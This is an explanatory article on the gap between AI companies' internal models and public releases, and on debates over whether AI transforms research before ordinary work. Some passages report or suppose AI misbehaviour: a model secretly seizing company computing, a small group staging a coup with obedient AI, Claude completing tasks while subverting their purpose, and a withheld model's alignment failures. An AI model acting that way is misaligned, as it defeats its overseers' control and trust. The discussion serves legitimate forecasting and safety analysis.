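# Uneven diffusion of advanced AI between internal research use and public deployment

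## What uneven diffusion means and how a new capability reaches the public

Uneven diffusion of advanced AI means that powerful systems change some kinds of work long before others. In the scenario under debate, AI transforms scientific research, the AI companies' own engineering and much office administration, while most people see little change in the products and services they use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides a small example from 2026. Its staff had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from late February, and Anthropic said in a risk update that employees were using it heavily for coding and generating data. The public used the older Claude Opus models until June, when Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI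 risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), employees were relying on an unreleased "Model 2", apparently more powerful than Mythos, for coding and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out step by step on its own). Anthropic had no plans to release it and explained that it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell.

### Access and adoption

Two separate gaps can lie behind a case like this. The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in months, between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers the public. It is a matter of access, of who has which model. The adoption gap is the difference between AI's effect on research and back offices and its effect on the services people deal with directly. It opens up after access, when some kinds of work change with a model to hand and others don't. (Back-office use covers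 work that customers never see, such as coding, accounts, claims processing and compliance.)

A gap between internal and public use can exist without a gap between kinds of work, and vice versa. If a developer releases each model on the day its own staff get it, there is no internal-public gap. A hospital that signs up that week might hand most of its billing claims to the model within a month, while five years later a patient with chest pain still waits for a doctor. If a developer instead keeps its best model to itself for a year and sells the previous year's, everyone outside the company is a year behind. But if banks use that older model as readily at the counter as in the accounts department, no kind of work is behind any other.

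The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Earlier release would shrink the internal-public gap but would not help the patient, who might instead benefit from a change in medical licensing. That change would not affect the company's head start. The internal-public gap is also awkward to measure, because it can be large in months but small in capability, or the reverse. A company may hold back a model for six months that is barely better than the one it sells, or hold back a far better one for only six weeks.

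### From training to open weights

A new capability, such as finding unknown flaws in software, tends to appear first in a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at the time. It can then reach more and more people in five stages: training, internal deployment, limited external access, public deployment and open-weight equivalents. Who can use the capability, who can inspect it and who knows it exists all change along the way.

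During training, hardly anyone uses the model in the ordinary sense. The developer's researchers save snapshots and test them, and they may keep a "helpful only" version without safeguards, as Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The developer does most of the inspection, though information sometimes gets out. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model codenamed "Spud", which had reportedly finished pretraining, the long first phase of training, and which the company had not yet released.

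Internal deployment begins when employees use a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. The move from training to internal use can be quick. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing whether an early version of Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems before opening it to widespread internal use, and this was its first such review. Companies then typically keep a model at this stage for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

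Most outside inspection of internal models happens at the developer's invitation. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it unusually deep access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written-out reasoning. Under the conditions described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a company could redact any information about itself or leave partway through without any announcement. Three legal frameworks, in California, New York and the European Union, call for developers to write reports on the risks of internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers send the sensitive parts, such as indicators of insider threats, to regulators in confidence.

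The public learns what the company publishes or accidentally reveals. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report, but the public learned of Mythos because a misconfigured content management system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, according to The Decoder.

The next stage is limited external access, in which selected partners can use a model but the general public cannot, usually for a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for example, gave Mythos Preview to eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 further groups that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project, so even a fairly large group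 of companies can use a model before its developer announces it. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October 2026 security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access.

Partners of this kind test the model narrowly, learning what it can do to their own software. Government institutes test more broadly. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with five developers. It had run more than 40 evaluations when The Decoder published *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker guardrails. Weaker guardrails help testers because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without guardrails.

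All of this depends on developers' consent. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages them to give the government and "trusted partners" early access but does not require it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), so it is unclear how independent its findings will be.

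Foreign governments wait longer for access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, yet in September it wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A month later, a British minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

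Once a model is deployed publicly, anyone who signs up or pays can use it, and anyone can know it exists. Academics, journalists, rival companies and members of the public test it by giving it tasks, though they can see only its answers and not its parameters. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that the American agreements provide for assessments after release, so government testers may continue their work too.

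Even after a release, the public may not have access to all of a model's capabilities. Fable 5, the version Anthropic released to everyone in June, has guardrails against certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, and Claude passes such requests to the older Opus 4.8. The company separately released the same model with fewer safeguards under the Mythos name, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public can therefore get a model's most sensitive capability later than the model itself, or not at all.

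The last stage usually involves a different model, called an open-weight equivalent. It is open-weight because anyone can download its parameters, and equivalent because it roughly matches what an earlier, closed model could do. Anyone with enough computing hardware can run it, inspect it, retrain it or remove its safeguards. Its maker can no longer control who uses it, suspend accounts or recall copies. The model is public knowledge by this stage, but nobody can say who is running it or what for, whereas during training the company knows every user and the public may not know that there is anything to use.

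A model may not pass through every stage. Model 2 may never be released outside the company, and a company that publishes a model's weights can move it straight from internal use to the final stage. Some developers might also deliberately stop short of public deployment. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying reporting by Axios in November 2026, described an option under discussion to offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications while keeping their full capabilities from the public. Under that arrangement, a model might affect the work of a biologist or a bank even though the bank's customers could not use it directly.

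### Why some work changes early and some late

An organisation can have a model without reorganising work around it. How quickly it reorganises depends a good deal on who is harmed when the model makes a mistake and who notices the mistake.

In research and back offices, the people using the model are mostly staff. They are few compared with a bank's customers or a hospital's patients, and their employer can train them in the tool's quirks or switch it off without having to apologise to anyone outside the organisation. Staff also catch many of the errors, for example when code fails its tests or a ledger doesn't balance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes the best current practice as having a human engineer review AI-written code before it is merged. Much of this work, such as tidying a database or looking for a proof, also needs no regulatory approval.

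Research has a further advantage, which is that it can throw failures away. Suppose a model's attempts at a proof fail 95 times in 100, and a checking program can tell the good ones from the bad. The mathematician keeps five proofs and loses some computing time. Now suppose a pharmacy puts a much more accurate model, right 99 times in 100, on its advice line, and 100,000 people call. A thousand of them get a wrong answer about their medicine, and they called precisely because they couldn't judge the answer for themselves. The researcher profits from the model's best attempts; the pharmacy has to answer for its worst. (The advantage shrinks where checking is slow. A model that proposes new drugs still has to wait for the trials.)

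So reliability is the first obstacle for services that deal with the public, and liability, regulation and distrust make it worse. A firm may have to pay for harm to strangers, in amounts it can't easily predict, and this may make a saving on wages look small. Regulation adds checks before a product reaches customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists examples such as crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, all designed for products whose main danger is to the buyer. Medicine and law also require licences, which authorities grant to people. Customers are slow to trust advice from a machine, and one well-publicised failure can put them off a service that nearly always works.

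These obstacles also reinforce each other. A regulator wants a long record of safe use before approving a service, but the service can't build that record until it has approval.

The line between early and late isn't clean, though. A chatbot deals directly with the public but needs no such slow approval, largely because it leaves the checking to the user and doesn't take over a licensed job. Compliance is back-office work, but regulators watch it closely. A coding error that staff miss can end up in software that millions of people use. The reasons above predict a tendency, but its strength is disputed.

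### Three views and what divides them

Some people expect AI to transform research, especially AI research, while the public still sees little of it. Others expect AI to automate ordinary jobs first, so that everyone notices well before it overtakes the best researchers. A third group expects institutions to slow AI's effects everywhere, in laboratories as well as in shops and clinics, leaving no sector very far ahead of the rest.

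Some of the disagreement is factual. Each view implies a different answer for 2026 about what AI has changed so far in research, offices and daily life. People also disagree about how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, and whether that lead is growing. A long lead would support the first view but wouldn't settle the matter, because experiments, computing power or its own managers can still hold up a company that has a remarkable model.

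It is also uncertain whether the public will notice advances in AI and then press for rules, since people may hear a great deal about AI and still not vote on it. Those who expect AI to replace ordinary jobs first tend to count on public pressure, while those who expect it to change research first worry that the pressure will come too late.

The views also differ on misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a dangerous capability stays inside a few companies for a long time, outsiders have to steal it or wait, and defenders have longer to prepare. If open-weight equivalents follow quickly, outsiders can soon use the capability without stealing it, and defenders have less time.

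Whether rules should apply to release or to internal use depends on most of the other disputed questions, especially when a model has its largest effects. If these come while only the developer is using the model, a rule that takes effect at release is too late. If they come only once millions of people and firms use it, rules on internal use would burden research and prevent little.

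## The view that AI will transform research before the public sees it

This view grew out of worries about losing control of AI. In an early argument for it in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now directs the AI Futures Project, objected to the habit of judging AI progress by gross domestic product. He argued that the date to watch was the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought it would probably come before world output began to grow noticeably faster.

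### Economic growth as a late signal

Kokotajlo reasoned that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of what AI can do, each with its own delay. There is no particular reason for the two delays to match, and he had several reasons to expect growth to take longer. To speed up the world economy, firms must design products, build factories and displace competitors that have already paid for theirs, but a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist needs only one model. It might pay a million dollars a day for that model, more than any firm would pay to replace clerks. Rival superpowers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling it. Or each generation of research tools might help build the next so quickly that far better ones exist by the time the first has any effect on growth.

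Kokotajlo also offered European expansion as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world output did not take off until about 1850. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, answered that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. By his figures, Britain's population grew almost 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly five times the world rate between 1000 BC and AD 1000. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought.

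Even if Kokotajlo is right about growth, the public won't necessarily be unaware of AI's progress. In one of his own examples, everybody is alarmed about AI well before growth speeds up, because weaker systems are making so much money. His argument shows that economic statistics give poor warning. For the public to see little, the decisive advances would also have to happen very quickly or in private.

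Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI might destroy humanity, argued in 2021 that AI would go quickly from useful to far more capable than people. He was replying to Paul Christiano, whose test for a slower transition (a "slow takeoff") was whether world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, against the usual 3% or so. Yudkowsky was confident that such a doubling would never happen. He expected growth to stay at around 5% until AI abruptly killed everyone.

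He argued partly that small changes in design can produce enormous changes in ability. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. The rest of his argument was that laws and regulations limit how much new technology changes the economy. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it. Perfect machine translation wouldn't open any borders, and an AI that could build houses would run into the laws that stop people building them now. A laboratory prototype faces none of these restrictions, so it can improve many times over while the economy barely changes.

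Christiano replied that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and that companies with trillions invested will put it to use. He expected coding assistants to start out poor, improve gradually, and make programming much faster well before anything drastic happened.

In 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 4%. OpenAI had a model of that standard by August 2025 but did not plan to release it for months, as Delaney and Acharya (2025) pointed out in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. This modestly supports Yudkowsky's view, though Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before any large economic effect. Coding assistants improved gradually while on sale to the public, much as Christiano expected.

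Christiano's own forecasts are now closer to Yudkowsky's view on output. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. If such a disaster happens that soon, world output will not have doubled in four years beforehand, because that requires growth of about 19% a year and actual growth has been far lower.

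### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published in April 2025, turns these arguments into a story with dates. Kokotajlo had written a similar piece in 2021, and Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years.

*AI 2027* tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 its best public model is Agent-0, which took about 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. To beat both China and its American competitors, the company concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* describes its next model, Agent-1, as good at many things but "great at helping with AI research". By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving about 50% faster than they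 would without AI's help.

A year later the company's automated researchers are nearly as good as the best human engineers, but their research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, only matches that of a below-average scientist. OpenBrain no longer sells its best model. It keeps Agent-2 for its own research, and only the company's leaders, the team involved and a few officials know what the model can do. By the middle of 2027, Agent-2 and its successor Agent-3 have automated most of the company's research, which runs at ten times its normal speed and eventually produces Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. In July the public gets Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3 but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

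The delay between internal and public models in this scenario is only months, but the public can fall far behind even if the delay doesn't grow. When research runs at ten times its normal speed, a four-month delay contains 40 months of ordinary progress. The secrecy doesn't last, because Agent-3-mini lets everyone see roughly where things stand, but in the scenario the public finds out only after most of the important decisions have been made.

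The team behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has since moved its forecasts later, then earlier. Kokotajlo said afterwards that the team already expected things to take longer than the scenario when they published it. In December 2025 they pushed their forecasts back by about three years, to 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. They then brought forward their forecasts for the "Automated Coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

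The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. All the group's forecasters now think that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the update in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

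The forecast moved back three years and then forward again within twelve months, which shows that it depends heavily on a few measurements. The latest change is based mainly on METR's report, whose key evidence outsiders can't check. The revisions also concern only the first half of the view, that AI will transform research.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, defines a "diffusion gap" that starts when AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs and ends when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. He is also unsure whether AI can keep speeding up AI research when there is far more research talent than computing power, and writes that the process might fizzle out or "go vertical".

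### Power that builds up unseen

In the same month as *AI 2027*, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, made a similar argument without a fictional scenario. They start with a company's incentives. AI researchers are its scarcest and most expensive workers, and if it could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions, the income from selling access to its models might look small by comparison. And if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, any access it sells before then helps its competitors.

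They admitted they had little evidence that companies were already acting on these incentives. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A newer company, Safe Superintelligence, says its first and only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will sell nothing before then.

Stix and colleagues next describe a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, which then takes over its job. They illustrate the speed with a rough calculation. Algorithms have been improving about threefold a year, so each year a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computation. If AI raises that to ninefold, the developer makes a year's progress at the old rate in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year, with a year's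 progress at the old rate taking four months. The ninefold case, which was hypothetical in 2025, is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026.

Outsiders might miss this progress because it comes from software. Governments and researchers have tended to watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, and a company that improves its algorithms needs neither. Stix and colleagues describe two ways power could then build up. A model that secretly pursues goals of its own could gain control of more and more of the company's computers while doing excellent work, or a few executives could use an obedient model for their own ends. A coup normally takes many conspirators, any of whom might refuse or talk, but with capable enough AI it might take only a handful. A government could also come to depend on a company's systems without anyone intending it.

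It is doubtful how much of this could stay hidden. Anthropic failed to keep even the existence of Mythos secret, and METR's researchers have now spent 11 weeks inside the company. The loop may also need more hardware than the argument assumes, because testing new algorithms requires experiments that run on chips. But METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and a large data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. A company could probably hide its progress for six months if it wanted to.

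### Why AI research could go first

This scenario requires AI to learn to do AI research before it has visibly taken over much other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at Epoch AI, expect the reverse, because research demands long-term planning and computer skills that would already let AI do many other jobs. One of their critics collected five reasons, some stronger than others, to expect AI research to be automated early.

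One argument for this view is that AI researchers are very highly paid, so if the first models that can replace a professional are expensive to run, they would save the most money by replacing AI researchers. This argument was more persuasive when capable models seemed likely to stay expensive, but by autumn 2026 Mowshowitz was reporting in *AI #188* that AI was getting cheaper at an unprecedented rate. The argument also applies to other highly paid professionals, such as surgeons and corporate lawyers.

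AI researchers, unlike surgeons and lawyers, have no licensing rules to protect them from automation. This makes AI easier to adopt in AI research than in medicine or law, though not easier than in marketing or ordinary programming. A new law could remove this advantage.

Research also rewards ability more than most work does. An outstanding researcher may achieve many times as much as an average one, while the gap between bookkeepers is much smaller. A model that reasons very well but is clumsy at office tasks would therefore be most valuable in research. The difficulty is research taste, which Mowshowitz still described in November as humans' main contribution. That may soon change. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on questions of taste that have checkable answers.

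AI researchers are also only partly free to discard failures. Small experiments are cheap to repeat, but some ideas can be shown to work only in a large training run, and no company can afford many failures on that scale. Bad work can also pass the tests. Delaney and Acharya mention that Claude has sometimes technically completed a task while subverting its purpose.

The most convincing reason for this view is that AI companies know their own work. They don't have to learn how a hospital or an insurer operates, they have years of records of how their engineers solved problems, and they can reorganise without asking a customer. By 2025, Google had trained a coding assistant on its private data for its own engineers. Anthropic has replaced GitHub, where most programmers store and review code, with its own system, Scion. According to *AI #190*, a small team built Scion in five months to cope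 with the amount of code the company now produces. AI companies also choose where to direct their efforts, so their belief that AI research will be transformed first may help make it true.

Governments could also push for advanced AI to be used in research before it is widely deployed. Faster research in chips, cyberwarfare and weapons would add more to a country's power than faster office work, even if faster office work would add more to its income.

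### Why a company would give up sales

The argument assumes that companies will hold back their new models. If they automated their research but still sold every model as soon as it worked, the public would see a great deal of the progress. This assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because a model that stays inside the company brings in no money from customers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic's total revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion. Such income pays for the chips that train the next model, and customers who can't get the best model from one company may go to another. A company that held back a new model would lose less than these totals, though, since it could keep selling its older ones.

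One reply is that companies will want to keep their models from competitors. Delaney and Acharya ask why a company would give competitors the tools that speed up its own research. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any model they can buy access to. Anthropic clearly has such concerns. It redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the material could have helped others speed up their research, as Mother Jones reported. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public that same month. Redacting evidence costs it no sales, whereas withholding a model would cost it many and achieve little if rivals had something similar a few months later. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a model for now, though it would become a strong one for a company well ahead of its rivals.

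Scarce computing power is a better reason to keep a model internal, at least for a while. A company that can't buy more chips has to choose between using them to serve customers and using them to run experiments. OpenAI cut some of its subscribers' usage limits in autumn 2026, which is consistent with a shortage, and Alexander expects a worldwide one in about 2028. Still, a company can raise its prices instead of withdrawing the model, and use the revenue to buy more chips later. Scarcity might justify selling an expensive model late or to very few customers, but it would hardly justify never selling it.

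The clearest example of a company giving up sales of a leading model involved safety. OpenAI abandoned the release of what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended, and offered the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Whether holding back a model for safety widens the gap between the company and the public depends on the danger. Employees can keep using a model that was withheld because customers might misuse it. But if the model itself is untrustworthy, letting it write the code for its successor may be riskier than selling it for accounting work, and a careful company would do neither. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell a safety reason from a commercial one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presents its decision to hold back Agent-2 as responsible, but it mainly wants the model for its own research.

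These replies explain delays much better than they explain a refusal to sell. But a delay may be enough for AI to transform research before the public sees it, depending on how fast research is moving. If research moves at twice the old speed, a company that keeps a model to itself for six months gets a year's worth of ordinary progress. At ten times the old speed, it gets five years' worth, which might seem worth a few quarters of lost sales.

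## The view that ordinary work will be automated first and everyone will notice

Most people who hold this view accept that AI will one day do research better than humans. But they expect companies to first build and sell a long series of weaker systems, which will take over so much ordinary work that everyone will notice. Paul Christiano bases his argument on how technology usually develops, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett base theirs on figures on where economic growth comes from.

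### Useful predecessors

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse AI will come before a very powerful one because it is easier to build, a point Christiano later put to Yudkowsky. If an incredibly intelligent AI could double the world economy in a year, a slightly less intelligent one should make it grow almost as fast, and firms would have every reason to use it. The most powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already transformed. Christiano expected this transformation to take years and thought everyone would probably be alarmed by the end of it.

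Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, though he expects AI to have large effects sooner, relative to the arrival of the most powerful systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed of takeoff matters. In a slow takeoff, people can test systems that are nearly as capable as humans, see what goes wrong and win governments' support. In a fast one, transformative AI arrives while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away.

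When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI will have predecessors but denied that the predecessors must have proportionate effects. He argued that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first aeroplane did not fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower. He also could not think of an earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. His other example was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which became good enough to start replacing other methods only in its second version.

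Christiano answered Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, and are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make their product ten times better. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department and sees its sales leap when it opens one, a mistake few firms make.

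Christiano's answer is convincing for abilities that companies can measure and sell, but depending on the job, a nearly finished technology may not be nearly as valuable as a finished one. A coding assistant that can write 60% of a program saves a programmer time, whereas a lorry that can drive itself for 95% of a journey may still need a driver for all of it. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

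### The revenue test

World output may not change much until late in AI development, so in an online discussion in 2023 Christiano proposed watching AI revenue instead. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive, meaning that world output doubled every year. People who expected a fast takeoff had to expect less revenue before that point, but they hadn't said how much less. Christiano suggested that their figure could be anywhere from $10 million a year, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, a little below his own forecast.

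He then spread their prediction evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so each of the six tenfold increases between $10 million and $10 trillion has a one-sixth chance of containing the takeoff. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, it has passed through two of the six. That outcome was certain on Christiano's view and had a probability of two thirds on the rival view, so the odds shift towards Christiano by 1 to 2/3, or 3 to 2. If there is still no takeoff at $100 billion, revenue has passed through four of the six and the shift is 3 to 1.

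| AI revenue per year | Share of the range used up | Shift in the odds towards Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 3 to 2 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | 69% | 3.2 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 to 1 |

The late-2026 figure combines the annualized revenues of the two largest sellers of AI models. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Someone who began undecided between the two views would now give Christiano's a probability of about 76%.

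These revenue figures are rough because the companies calculate their annual rates differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's methods to OpenAI overestimated its revenue by $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). These differences hardly matter on a logarithmic scale. Replacing Anthropic's annual rate with four times its actual third-quarter revenue, as given in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), changes the result only to 3.1 to 1. Using the whole generative AI market, which *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts at nearly $200 billion, gives 3.5 to 1.

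The range matters far more, and Christiano chose it. If it began at $100 billion instead of $10 million, revenue of $131 billion would shift the odds by only about 1.06 to 1.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expected a fast takeoff, objected in the same discussion that the rival view makes no prediction about this revenue. Byrnes thought that today's language models were not early forms of the AI that would eventually take off, so their earnings were irrelevant. Byrnes compared the view to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, though nobody would treat it as having predicted every half-life with equal probability. Byrnes also argued that it had long been obvious that AI could earn $1 billion, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were using poor machine translation in the 1990s.

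Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. He asked where weaker AI's revenue would stop if it can't reach $10 trillion, and what principle would allow $1 trillion but rule out $10 trillion. Byrnes suggested that language models might level off at about the importance of the internet or the car, mainly assisting skilled people instead of replacing them.

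Christiano is right that the rival view has to rule out some outcomes. But Byrnes can reasonably place nearly all of the probability above $1 trillion, in which case revenue of $131 billion is almost no evidence. The test works best against people who doubted that models like today's would ever earn much. Christiano also conceded that revenue can never be evidence for a fast takeoff before one happens. For example, if one person expects the world to end on a fixed date and another expects it to end at some random moment before then, each day it doesn't end is evidence against the second person's view.

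### Research as a small part of the economy

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that AI's effect on scientific progress might surpass everything else, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also described research as the main way AI would benefit people. Erdil and Barnett reply in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research contributes less to growth than these executives assume.

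Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to research by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public research, which is much smaller in scale but passes more of its benefits on to others. Together, private and public research account for about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

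American firms spend about $1 trillion a year on private research and $5 trillion on capital, such as machines and buildings. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett therefore argue that a company with an AI that could do any job would earn most by automating whatever the economy already spends most on. Firms also have less incentive to use AI for research because others copy their discoveries and capture part of the benefit.

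They accept that full automation of research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. They also consider whether official figures understate research. Even if research were responsible for all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain, they calculate that a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

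These are good reasons to expect most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work, but they don't show that ordinary work will change first. A small part of the economy can change early if it is easier to automate. The averages also combine AI research with every other kind of research. AI companies value AI research because it helps them build their next model, and national accounts contain very little information about that value.

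Erdil and Barnett therefore also need to argue that research is hard to automate. They judged that six of the 14 tasks on a list of medical scientists' work need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic or mathematics. These include writing grant applications and standardising drug dosages. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks on the list, which begins with handling toxic materials safely. They argue that by the time an AI can do the whole job, it will also have the skills to do most office jobs, and firms will already have used it for those.

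Some of the other eight tasks do require manual work, such as preparing tissue samples. But Erdil and Barnett also excluded planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, where the main difficulty is managing a long project, and models have become much better at long projects since 2025. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

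### Why more researchers may not be enough

Erdil and Barnett doubt that a company could use automated AI research to advance rapidly in private, even if that automation came early. If the company has millions of artificial researchers but no additional chips for their experiments, most of the researchers may have to wait to run them.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, and firms respond by using 0.7% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.7. At zero, extra units of one input are useless without more of the other, like extra bus drivers without more buses. At one or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. Between zero and one, extra labour helps, but a fixed supply of machines eventually limits how much it can add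 to output.

Erdil and Barnett found no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. A standard formula shows what this implies:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the speed of AI progress, K is computing power, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Y, K and L all start at 1, and the two coefficients of ½ give computing power and labour equal weight. With σ at 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. If computing power stays at 1 while labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and Y approaches a limit of (½)^(1/ρ), which equals 2^2.33, or about 5. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.5 times as fast.

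A company at this ceiling would still make five years of ordinary progress in a year, until new ideas became harder to find. But it couldn't reach the tenfold speed of *AI 2027* without more chips. Chips require money, factories and electricity, and Erdil and Barnett point out that AI can speed up chip production only if firms use it throughout the semiconductor industry and probably well beyond. A bottleneck in computing would therefore force companies to deploy AI widely, where people would notice it. Data centres already attract public attention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

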